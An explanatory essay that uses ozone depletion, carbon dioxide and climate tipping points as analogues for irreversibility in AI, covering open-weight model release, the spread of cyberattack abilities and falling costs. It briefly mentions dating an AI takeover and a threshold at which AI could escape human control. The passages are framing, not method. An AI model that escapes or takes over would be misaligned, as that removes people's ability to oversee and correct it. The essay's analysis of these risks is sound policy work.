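# Committed damage, atmospheric lifetimes and tipping points as analogues for points of no return in AI

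## What do the climate terms mean, and who applies them to AI?

Some environmental damage goes on after people stop causing it. The ozone layer, which screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, kept thinning for years after governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible. Carbon dioxide from twentieth-century power stations will still be warming the planet many centuries from now. Parts of the climate system, such as the ice sheets, may have thresholds past which they keep changing on their own.

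Writers on artificial intelligence borrow from these cases. A company that publishes a powerful AI model cannot recall the copies. Abilities once limited to a few laboratories spread to many other groups. People may hand decisions to AI systems and then be unable to take them back. Each of these could have a point of no return, a moment after which a given group can no longer prevent an outcome. Whether the climate comparison supports such a claim depends on which physical process the writer has in mind and what the writer means by "irreversible".

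### Three physical ideas

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They react with almost nothing near the ground, so they drift upward until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The atmospheric lifetime of a gas is the time natural processes take to reduce it to about 37% of its starting amount, with no new emissions. For the main CFCs, this is about fifty years to a century. The damage comes from the stock, the amount that has built up in the air, but a ban acts only on the flow, the amount added each year. Even the flow does not stop at once, because old refrigerators and foams hold a bank of CFCs that have yet to leak out.

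Carbon dioxide is the usual example of committed damage, which is future harm that past actions will cause even if a stated activity stops now. The amount of harm depends on which activity stops. *Committed climate warming* (Matthews and Weaver, 2010) distinguishes two cases that public debate had confused. The planet would keep warming if the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air stayed fixed, but temperatures would soon level off or even drift down if people stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether. The cases differ because oceans and plants absorb part of what people emit, so keeping the concentration steady requires continued emissions. Climate scientists use the term "zero emissions commitment" for the further change in temperature after carbon dioxide emissions fall to zero. Even if this commitment is small, the warming that has already happened remains.

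A tipping point is a threshold past which a change in a system sustains itself. For example, as an ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Crossing such a threshold isn't always irreversible, although the introduction to C2G's *How should policymakers address the risk of climate tipping points?* (2023), an interview with the OECD's environment director, calls these thresholds "points of no return". Some self-sustaining changes would reverse if the temperature fell back to its old level. Others would reverse only if it fell a good deal further, a property known as hysteresis. A change can also be abrupt without being permanent. The IPCC's *Annex VII Glossary*, from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines abrupt climate change as a large change that takes a few decades or less and persists for at least a few decades. Overshoot means going past a threshold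 for a time and then coming back. Global Tipping Points' *Governance* predicts that warming will soon overshoot 1.5°C, so it now matters in practice how long a system can stay beyond its threshold before the change takes hold.

### Four meanings of "irreversible"

People use the one word for at least four situations, and the sensible response differs in each.

| Meaning | After the cause stops | Climate case | What action can still do |
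|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing harm | The harm goes on for a time, then heals | Ozone loss from CFCs | Shorten the delay, for instance by destroying banks |
| Lasting harm | The harm stops growing but does not heal within any period people plan for | Warming from carbon dioxide | Prevent any more of it |
| Costly reversal | The harm heals only at great expense, or only if people push the cause far below its old level | An ice sheet that regrows only in a colder climate than the one that melted it | Pay for repair, if the price is bearable |
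| Permanent loss | Nothing can undo it | Extinction of a species | Act beforehand or not at all |

A single case can move between rows. Warming from carbon dioxide counts as lasting harm if people only stop emitting, but as costly reversal if they also remove the gas from the air.

Confusing these terms has harmed climate policy. In 2010 a report by the US National Research Council described past warming as essentially irreversible for about a thousand years. Climate Central (2013) reported that policymakers then repeatedly cited it to justify delay, as though no action could affect future warming. Matthews and Solomon, who had helped write the report, objected in *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable* (2013): "Irreversibility of past changes does not mean that further warming is unavoidable." Skeptical Science, a website that corrects common mistakes about climate, attributes the inertia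 to the human economy rather than the physics. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI. Nobody can recall a published model, but that is no evidence that the next, more capable one has to follow.

The official scientific definition of "irreversible" is narrower than the everyday one. *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (The World, 2014) quotes the IPCC's fifth assessment report, which defines a changed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes significantly longer than the change did. This definition transfers badly to AI for two reasons. It compares two durations, so a leak that happens in an hour and takes a week to clean up would count as irreversible. It also considers only natural recovery, whereas recovery from most AI harms, if it happens at all, will depend on people's actions.

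The word also doesn't imply that a change is bad. In *Irreversibilities in climate action*, a talk for the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, Wilson (2025) applied it to renewable power reaching the same cost as its rivals and to electric cars doing so in Norway. A shift to a product that keeps getting cheaper as more people buy it is also hard to reverse, and climate campaigners welcome these shifts.

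### Who draws the comparison

The climate idea borrowed with the clearest purpose is about timing. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), the philosopher Toby Ord said that where the effects of climate change are "very delayed", the catastrophe dates from the last moment when people could have acted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, quotes the remark in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover* to date an AI takeover the same way. Ord immediately made the same point using an asteroid, so the idea depends on a delay between cause and catastrophe, not on atmospheric chemistry.

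Other writers use the climate comparison to draw political lessons. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 Second Thoughts essay by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, mostly gives advice on strategy, such as building organisations, keeping the message hopeful and expecting the work to take decades. Newman is sceptical of thresholds, arguing that each tenth of a degree makes things somewhat worse and that targets such as 1.5°C are "rallying cries, not fundamental properties of the Earth's climate system". The essay expects most AI harms, such as spam and job loss, to grow in the same gradual way. Newman makes one exception, for the threshold at which AI could escape human control, but adds that nobody can base a safety target on it because nobody knows where it lies. The essay also lists differences between the two problems. Thermometers measure warming, but there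 is no comparable instrument for AI capability, and especially not for AI risk. AI will probably move faster, and its worst case is human extinction, which Newman does not think climate change could plausibly cause.

*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), written by someone who has spent a career in climate advocacy, takes a similar view of thresholds. Its first lesson is titled "We built a cliff that wasn't there". Campaigners had led people to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge, although the science described many thresholds at different temperatures, some unfolding over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, the movement had to explain that it had not lost. The essay warns that arguments over when artificial general intelligence (AI about as able as people across most tasks) will arrive could build a second imaginary cliff, and it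 recommends preparations that hold up whichever forecast proves right. This is compatible with Newman's exception, since a threshold can exist without anyone being able to find it, but it does count against organising a whole policy around one date.

The essay's second lesson bears more directly on committed damage. For years climate campaigners treated adaptation (sea walls, better warnings, drought-resistant crops) as surrender, and the places that most needed it got it late. Preventing further harm does not help the people who will be affected by harm already on its way. The author suspects that AI safety has the same blind spot, and that research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) crowds out preparation for harms that happen anyway.

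In the post *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren writes that both debates "center around a point of no return". For AI, that point is the singularity, when systems begin to improve themselves and progress takes off, and for climate it is the tipping points at which further warming sets off irreversible changes. Dahlgren uses the resemblance to argue that AI safety has become a mainstream problem of political will and global coordination. That conclusion may well be right, but it depends little on the shared point of no return and more on evidence about public opinion and the supply of technical fixes.

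Stéphane Chatonsky, an Australian company director who invests in AI firms, makes a stronger claim. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (2026), he writes that loss of human control would be "irreversible in a stronger sense than even severe climate change", and that the world therefore needs an AI counterpart to the IPCC, reporting perhaps every six months. Chatonsky doesn't explain the stronger sense. The obvious reading is that the loss would be permanent, but that would require an argument that nobody could ever regain control, and he only raises the possibility. In *Governing the unprecedented*, Schwab, who has a background in climate governance, argues for precaution before AI crosses dangerous thresholds, drawing on the ozone treaty, which governments negotiated within two years.

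Many of the other comparisons between climate and AI are not about irreversibility. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) uses the European Union's carbon market as a model and notes that the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* also looks to climate for policy tools. These comparisons depend on whether the tools would work for AI, so a reader can accept them while doubting every claim about points of no return.

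### What makes an analogy evidence

A long list of resemblances proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines, but we shouldn't conclude that lines of the same length flock together because swans of the same colour tend to.

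Philosophers sort the features of an analogy into three groups, using terms that the encyclopedia traces to the economist John Maynard Keynes and that the philosopher of science Mary Hesse developed in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the known similarities between the familiar case and the new one, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is everything true of the familiar case that might or might not hold in the new one, and the conclusion at issue always comes from this group. If CFCs are compared with an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, the positive analogy includes the fact that release adds to a stock the releaser cannot recall. The negative analogy includes the fact that anyone can copy a file, while a gas does not copy itself. Whether some steady process takes old models out of use, as sunlight takes CFCs out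 of the air, belongs to the neutral analogy until someone investigates.

Hesse also required that the shared features be causally linked to the conclusion in the familiar case, and she rejected an analogy if an essential part of that link turned out to be missing from the new case. Physicists had long pictured heat as a flowing fluid, but Hesse held that this analogy failed once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The encyclopedia argues that her rule is too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. For example, the comparison between CFCs and AI models could fail as a guide to how fast a harm fades but still support the narrower conclusion that a ban on new releases leaves earlier ones in circulation.

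In 2010, Paul Bartha turned this into a two-step procedure. The first step is to state exactly what connects the known similarities to the conclusion in the familiar case, which Bartha calls the prior association. The second is to ask whether the same connection could hold in the new case or whether some known difference breaks it, which he calls the potential for generalization. For ozone, the connection is that chlorine compounds stay in the air and stay reactive. Someone who argues from ozone to AI has to name what persists in the AI case and explain why it stays harmful.

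Even a good analogy usually shows only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. Laboratory electricity was also attracted to pointed metal. Franklin knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve, but he guessed that lightning would share it too and wrote, "Let the experiment be made." The analogy was useful because it suggested a test. Analogies that nobody tests can do harm, because researchers start to gather only the data that fit them.

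For comparisons between climate and AI, Bartha's two steps come down to four questions:

1. **What builds up?** Copies of a model, the number of groups with a dangerous ability, and people's dependence on AI are different stocks, and a claim about one need not hold for another.
2. **What removes it?** Without some account of removal, "it will last" is a guess.
3. **What exactly is supposed to stop?** Matthews and Weaver's fixed concentrations and zero emissions lead to different futures. So might an end to training new models and an end to running the ones that exist.
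4. **If the cause were restored to its old level, would the old state return?** This separates a slow recovery from hysteresis, and both from permanent loss.

An analogy clarifies if answering these questions produces a checkable claim or changes a decision; otherwise it is only decorative. Ord's remark about delayed effects doesn't predict anything measurable, but anyone who accepts it will judge a ten-year plan against an earlier deadline. Dahlgren's pairing of the singularity with tipping points has so far neither produced a checkable claim nor changed a decision, because it doesn't specify what would have to return to its old level for the change to count as undone.

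## Why did the ozone layer stay damaged after CFCs were banned?

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. Scientists still expect ozone over Antarctica to stay below its 1980 level until about 2066.

Politics caused some of the delay, and the rest was physical. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, though governments tightened it at later meetings. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) dates the worldwide ban on making CFCs for uses that release them to 2010. But the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), an international panel's review for the treaty (hosted online by the US agency NOAA), shows that emissions had been falling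 steeply since the late 1980s, while chlorine and bromine in the air began to decline only around 2000.

### How CFCs reach and destroy ozone

CFCs last because nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them. Rain doesn't wash them out because they barely dissolve in water. Hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that forms in sunlit air, breaks down many other gases by pulling off hydrogen atoms, but CFCs contain no hydrogen. Ultraviolet light of a short enough wavelength would split them, but the oxygen and ozone overhead absorb it first.

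A small chemical difference can greatly change how long a gas lasts in the atmosphere. CFC-11, one of the two most common CFCs, lasts about 52 years. Chloroform, which has the same structure except for a hydrogen atom in place of the fluorine, has a lifetime of 149 days, according to NOAA.

With nothing to remove them, CFCs mix through the lower atmosphere and rise slowly into the stratosphere, the layer between roughly 10 and 50 kilometres up that holds most of the world's ozone. There, ultraviolet light knocks a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule. An ozone molecule is three oxygen atoms joined together (O₃), and chlorine destroys it in two steps:

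Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again. A single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts to form a less reactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride. These compounds eventually sink into the lower atmosphere, where rain removes them.

The damage is worst over Antarctica because of the cold. Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, encircles the continent and traps the air inside, which becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, the less reactive chlorine compounds turn into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, ozone disappears within weeks. This seasonal thinning is the ozone hole, which closes when the vortex breaks up and air from elsewhere flows in.

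### The arithmetic of a long-lived gas

One equation describes how the stock of such a gas changes:

dC/dt = E − C/τ

C is the amount in the air, E is the amount people emit each year, and τ (tau) is the atmospheric lifetime. The last term, C/τ, is natural removal, which takes out the same fraction of C every year. That fraction is about 1.9% for CFC-11 and about 1% for CFC-12, the other common CFC, because CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 102 years.

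If emissions stop completely, E is zero and the solution is:

C(t) = C(0)e^(−t/τ)

After one lifetime the exponent is −1 and 37% of the gas remains, which is where the definition of atmospheric lifetime comes from.

| Gas | Lifetime | Left after 1 year | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chloroform | 149 days | 9% | None | None |
| CFC-11 | About 52 years | 98% | 38% | 15% |
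| CFC-12 | About 102 years | 99% | 61% | 38% |

The equation also explains why the stock can keep growing while emissions fall. The stock shrinks only when E drops below C/τ. For CFC-12, annual emissions had to fall to about 1% of the amount already in the air before the stock could level off, and the stock kept rising into the early 2000s.

Steady emissions, however small, also keep the stock from reaching zero. The stock settles where removal balances emissions, at annual emissions multiplied by the gas's atmospheric lifetime (E × τ). For a gas with a lifetime of 100 years, a leak of 1,000 tonnes a year eventually sustains 100,000 tonnes in the air.

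### Slow transport and leaking banks

Slow transport adds to the delay caused by long lifetimes. Air takes roughly three years to travel from the ground to the lower stratosphere over the mid-latitudes, and five or six over the poles. Total chlorine peaked in about 1993 near the ground, but around 2000 over Antarctica. Slow transport shifts both the rise and the fall a few years later without slowing the decline.

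Banks slow the decline because they keep emissions, E, above zero after production ends. If old equipment and foam hold an amount B and leak a fraction f of it each year, they emit f × B a year. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank of CFC-11 is half as large as the amount in the air and leaks 4% a year. It would then emit 2% of the atmospheric stock each year, slightly more than natural processes remove. The atmospheric stock would hold steady or rise slowly for a while, even with no new production.

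The banks are the only one of these delays that people can do anything about. Nobody has a practical way to remove CFCs from the open air or speed up the movement of air through the stratosphere, but a crew can drain an old refrigerator and destroy the gas. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that the treaty's fund for developing countries is helping 127 of them list their banks of used or unwanted substances and plan collection and disposal. In November 2026 the treaty's members approved another method for destroying concentrated CFCs, the steam plasma arc. This work becomes less useful with each year of delay, because more of the gas has already leaked.

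### When will the ozone layer recover?

Many gases carry chlorine or bromine into the stratosphere, and they break up at different rates. Scientists combine their contributions into one number, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine. For each gas, they take the concentration near the ground a few years earlier, because the gas takes time to rise. They multiply it by the number of chlorine atoms in each molecule and by the share of molecules that have broken up by the time they arrive, then add up the results for all the gases. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine, so each bromine atom counts as about sixty chlorine atoms.

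This measure was 1,071 parts per trillion over the mid-latitudes in 1980, or about one chlorine atom per billion molecules of air. Reimann and colleagues describe the return to that level as a widely accepted benchmark for recovery.

According to NOAA's 2022 assessment, if current policies stay in place, the total amount of ozone overhead should return to 1980 values around 2040 for most of the world (between 60° north and 60° south), around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates are due for revision. The new assessment's executive summary is already out, and the full report will follow at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

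Most of the world should get its ozone back decades before chlorine returns to its 1980 level, partly because other gases also affect ozone. Carbon dioxide and methane cool the upper stratosphere and change how air circulates there, and NOAA expects them to raise global ozone above its natural 1960s level during this century. Nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, reduces ozone. The 2040 date is therefore a poor guide to how long CFCs last.

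Evidence of the recovery is uneven. Measurements clearly show that chlorine is falling. Ozone is recovering over Antarctica, and in the upper stratosphere elsewhere it is recovering about as fast as models predict. But in the lower stratosphere outside the polar regions, scientists have not detected the small recovery that models predict. NOAA has low confidence in the limited evidence that total ozone outside the Antarctic has started to recover. For most of the planet, recovery is therefore still largely a prediction, though one based on well-understood chemistry.

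### Emissions that the ban left out

The treaty restricts ozone-depleting substances that people release in use, but exempts those that factories use as feedstocks, the raw ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators accepted this exemption because they assumed that only about 0.5% of feedstock production would escape and that production would decline. Reimann and colleagues found that feedstock use instead rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that typically about 3.6% of production escapes.

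The clearest evidence came from carbon tetrachloride, an ingredient (or feedstock) for CFCs and some of their replacements. After governments banned its other uses in 2010, air measurements still implied emissions of several tens of thousands of tonnes a year. The estimated 0.5% leakage, together with by-products from making PVC plastic and emissions from old landfills, could not account for that much. Researchers eventually raised the leakage estimate for this gas to 4.3%. For most other feedstocks, comparing atmospheric measurements with reported production gave 2 to 4%. An independent count of losses at each stage gave 3.6%: 2.5% in production, 0.5% in distribution and 0.6% in conversion to the final product.

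Reimann and colleagues then projected three futures from 2024 onward:

| Feedstock emissions | Total emissions in 2050 (thousand tonnes, weighted by harm to ozone relative to CFC-11) | Mid-latitude chlorine back at 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at current leakage rates | 63 | 2073 |
| Fall to 0.5% of production | 30 | 2066 |
| Stop completely | 15 | 2065 |

At current leakage rates, the ozone layer would recover about 7 years later (range 6 to 11) than at the 0.5% rate negotiators assumed. At that assumed rate, the feedstock exemption would delay recovery by only about a year. The 2022 assessment estimated that ending feedstock emissions would bring recovery forward by almost 4 years, but the new estimate is 8 years.

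The projection depends on guesses about industry as well as on chemistry. It assumes, for example, that production of carbon tetrachloride will grow by 4% a year until 2034 and then stay level, and that there will be decades of growth in HCFC-142b, an ingredient in a plastic used in electric-car batteries. The delay will be shorter if those markets shrink. If they hold up, concentrations will level off, as the stock equation predicts for steady emissions. The study projects that carbon tetrachloride and two other feedstock gases will have stopped declining by 2100.

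These extra years count as committed damage if we assume that only the uses the treaty already bans will stop. If all emissions stopped, most of the delay would be avoided, because it comes from factories that are still running and could leak less.

### A small hole in 2025 and a large one in 2026

The last two Antarctic springs point to opposite conclusions about the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The ozone shortfall that year peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010 (WMO, 2026).

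A year later the hole covered an average of 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) during the peak season, and NOAA (2026) ranks it as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Rankings vary with the data and the measure. Sustainability Online's *Antarctic ozone hole closes after reaching third-highest area on record* (2026) reports that new data put it third and that it closed on 5 December.

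Chlorine can't explain the swing in the ozone hole's size. Between 2016 and 2020, chlorine from the controlled gases fell by about 15 parts per trillion a year, or about half a percent of the roughly 3,200 parts per trillion near the ground, and less chlorine would not enlarge the hole.

The weather does explain it. Large-scale atmospheric waves normally disturb the polar vortex and carry ozone toward the pole. *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026) records that these waves were stronger than normal in the southern hemisphere in 2025. In August and September 2026 they were especially weak, so the vortex stayed unusually large and strong, and more of the air inside it was cold enough for the chlorine reactions.

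The slow recovery still shows up if the weather is held constant. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000, or about 10 to 20% above its actual average area. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole appeared. This decline is much better evidence of recovery than the size of any one year's hole.

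### Why the damage heals

The ozone layer can recover because sunlight continually makes more ozone. It splits oxygen molecules, and the freed atoms join other oxygen molecules to form ozone (O₃). The amount of ozone depends on the balance between production and destruction, so it rises again when chlorine falls, with no sign of hysteresis.

CFCs also leave the atmosphere without human effort. Each gas declines at a steady rate, so a single lifetime can describe its decline, which is not true of carbon dioxide.

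These features limit the harm from acting late. In the simple equation, a gas takes τ × ln(peak ÷ safe level) to fall from its peak to a chosen safe level. Doubling the peak therefore adds a fixed wait, about 36 years for CFC-11 and 71 years for CFC-12. NOAA's 2022 assessment includes an extreme case of uncontrolled growth at 3 to 3.5% a year, which would double emissions, and in time the stock, every 20 to 23 years. Two more decades of inaction could therefore have added several decades of damage, but would not have made the damage permanent.

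Whether there was a point of no return depends on the outcome. By 1987 it was too late to prevent ozone holes in the 1990s, since much of the chlorine was already in the air, but the ozone layer could still be saved and would eventually recover once emissions had fallen far enough. The Ozone Secretariat notes that the extra ultraviolet light raises the risk of skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. A recovery in 2066 will not undo deaths from skin cancer in the meantime.

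Recovery also depends on emissions staying low, which requires monitoring. Monitoring stations detected unexpected emissions of CFC-11 after the ban, scientists traced at least half of them to one region, and large reductions followed. But NOAA could not determine in its 2022 assessment whether all the unexpected emissions had ended, because of gaps in the network and uncertainty about leaks from banks. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed adding stations in poorly covered regions, especially in the global South. They could not agree on the arrangements for host countries, and the meeting ended without a decision on monitoring.

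## Is a released AI model like a long-lived gas?

Sunlight slowly breaks up CFCs, but no comparable natural process removes copies of an AI model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that such models "cannot be recalled" and come with "no undo button".

Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is irreversible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains that weights "remain permanently accessible" once someone publishes them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also call release irreversible in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models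 on Cyber?* concludes that an open release permanently ends these options and so creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

It is easier to conclude that a released model's file is permanent than that its risk is, because how long the risk lasts depends on what people do with the file and how well everyone else prepares.

### Copies that replace themselves

The stock equation for a gas, dC/dt = E − C/τ, needs one more term to describe copies of a model:

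dN/dt = E + mN − xN

N is the number of copies, and E is the number people download from the developer each year. m is the rate at which holders of a copy make new ones, and x is the rate at which copies disappear because someone deletes a file or a disk fails.

A ban on further releases sets E to zero. The number of copies, unlike the amount of a gas, then falls only if people delete copies faster than they make them. No physical law fixes either rate.

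A single remaining copy of a model also matters far more than a single remaining molecule of a gas. Removing half of a gas roughly halves the damage it does, but if 99% of the copies of a model are deleted, anyone who kept one can replace the rest in an afternoon. Suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy and that each has a 99% chance of having deleted it ten years later. If they decide independently, the chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. The comparison with CFCs therefore understates how long a released model can last, since even a gas with a lifetime of a century eventually goes away.

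The law offers no better way to recall a released model than engineering does. Meta's licence forbids military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes.

No one can measure how many copies of a released model exist, because they sit on private machines. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that it is difficult to track where open models spread and what people do with them. By contrast, monitoring stations detected the unexpected emissions of CFC-11 because the gas mixes through the whole atmosphere.

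### What makes a copy dangerous, and for how long

Unlike a CFC molecule, which destroys ozone without anyone deciding that it should, a model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and the largest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), far too many for a home computer. But the hardware obstacle doesn't last long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less earlier.

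The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records broad agreement that people should judge openness by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds compared with alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. The harm from a release is then roughly the number of harmful uses multiplied by the extra damage in each, beyond what the user could have done without the model. That extra damage can shrink towards zero even if the file lasts forever.

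The marginal risk from a released model can shrink as newer models replace it, which happened quickly in 2026. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out in June. Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level. An attacker who has the best of these models gains little from GLM-5.2, so the marginal risk from GLM-5.2 is now probably small. But this makes nobody safer, just as replacing CFCs with a gas that destroys more ozone would not have protected the ozone layer.

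Better defences make people safer, and they are the closest counterpart in AI to the sunlight that breaks up CFCs. Once engineers fix a flaw in a program, for example, no copy of any model can use it against an updated machine. But how quickly defences improve depends on how hard people work and what they are trying to protect, so no single lifetime describes how long a released model stays dangerous.

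### The ability spreads without the file

In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic kept the weights private and at first gave access only to trusted defenders. By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model close to it in ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it was also strong at building complete attacks.

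That analysis comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's figures are consistent with it. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview's weights, but the ability became public because another developer built a model with much the same skills. So an ability can become impossible to recall even if its first developer never releases anything. As long as other developers keep training models, protecting the weights delays the spread but does not stop it.

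How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this method, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind, and the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

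The gap in cybersecurity is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index. AISI runs its own tests on short hacking tasks and on "ranges", which are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many steps.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka's general comparison, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
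| The same, best American open-weight model | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's ranges, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI's new ranges, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

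Several known errors make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with unreleased models. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

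It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in cybersecurity through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and its December tests suggest that the gap has "broadly held" since. On Epoch's general index, the average gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months for the period since January 2026. All these figures come from a period when the leading companies were selling products and publishing research that their followers could learn from, so we can't infer from them how quickly a follower would reach the same capabilities alone.

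The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. Moonshot measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights, as Maier describes. Even so, AISI found the model comparable to Mythos 5 on its new ranges. (Neither completed the hardest one.)

### A fixed ability gets cheaper

Catching up also costs less as time passes. Chips improve and developers find more efficient ways to train, so the price of building a model with any given ability falls. If it falls threefold each year, then:

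cost after t years = starting cost ÷ 3^t

If the cost of building a capability fell by two-thirds each year, one that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.2 million after four years. A great many organisations could then afford to build it, rather than only the governments and large companies that can spend $100 million on a single model.

The threefold rate is an assumption, but it has some support. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a fixed level of language performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is slightly less than a threefold fall each year, before counting cheaper chips. The estimate is old by the standards of the field, and the result depends heavily on the rate. After four years, the $100 million capability would cost $6.25 million if the cost fell twofold a year, but $10,000 if it fell tenfold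 a year.

Recent prices for running models suggest a faster decline. AISI compared the cost of running pairs of models on hacking tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. A second pair showed a smaller drop, from $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 for GLM-5.2, released four months later. These are advertised prices from different companies, so they partly reflect profit margins. They also cover running a model, whereas the $100 million example concerns training one. But someone who can download the weights only has to pay to run the model.

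The formula has the same shape as the one for a gas after emissions stop. If the cost falls threefold each year, it reaches 37% of its starting level in about eleven months, which would be its "lifetime". But while CFC-11 destroys less ozone as it thins out, the falling cost lowers a barrier to using an AI ability. More people can then use it, so waiting makes the hazard worse unless defences improve faster.

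In 2023, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described two effects of models becoming cheaper to build. The "access effect" is that a small group can build last year's model, and the "performance effect" is that the richest developers can build something better. Those developers therefore tend to discover a dangerous ability first, while it is still too expensive for most others, and they can warn people about it.

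### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the period between an ability's first appearance and its wide spread an "adaptation buffer". On this view, the eventual spread is a catastrophe only if society has not adjusted by the time it happens.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which abilities exist or how they spread. It argues that relying only on controls over the models themselves becomes less feasible as development gets cheaper, and that society needs both controls and adaptation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further, calling the wide spread of open-weight models inevitable and urging work on resilience to their risks.

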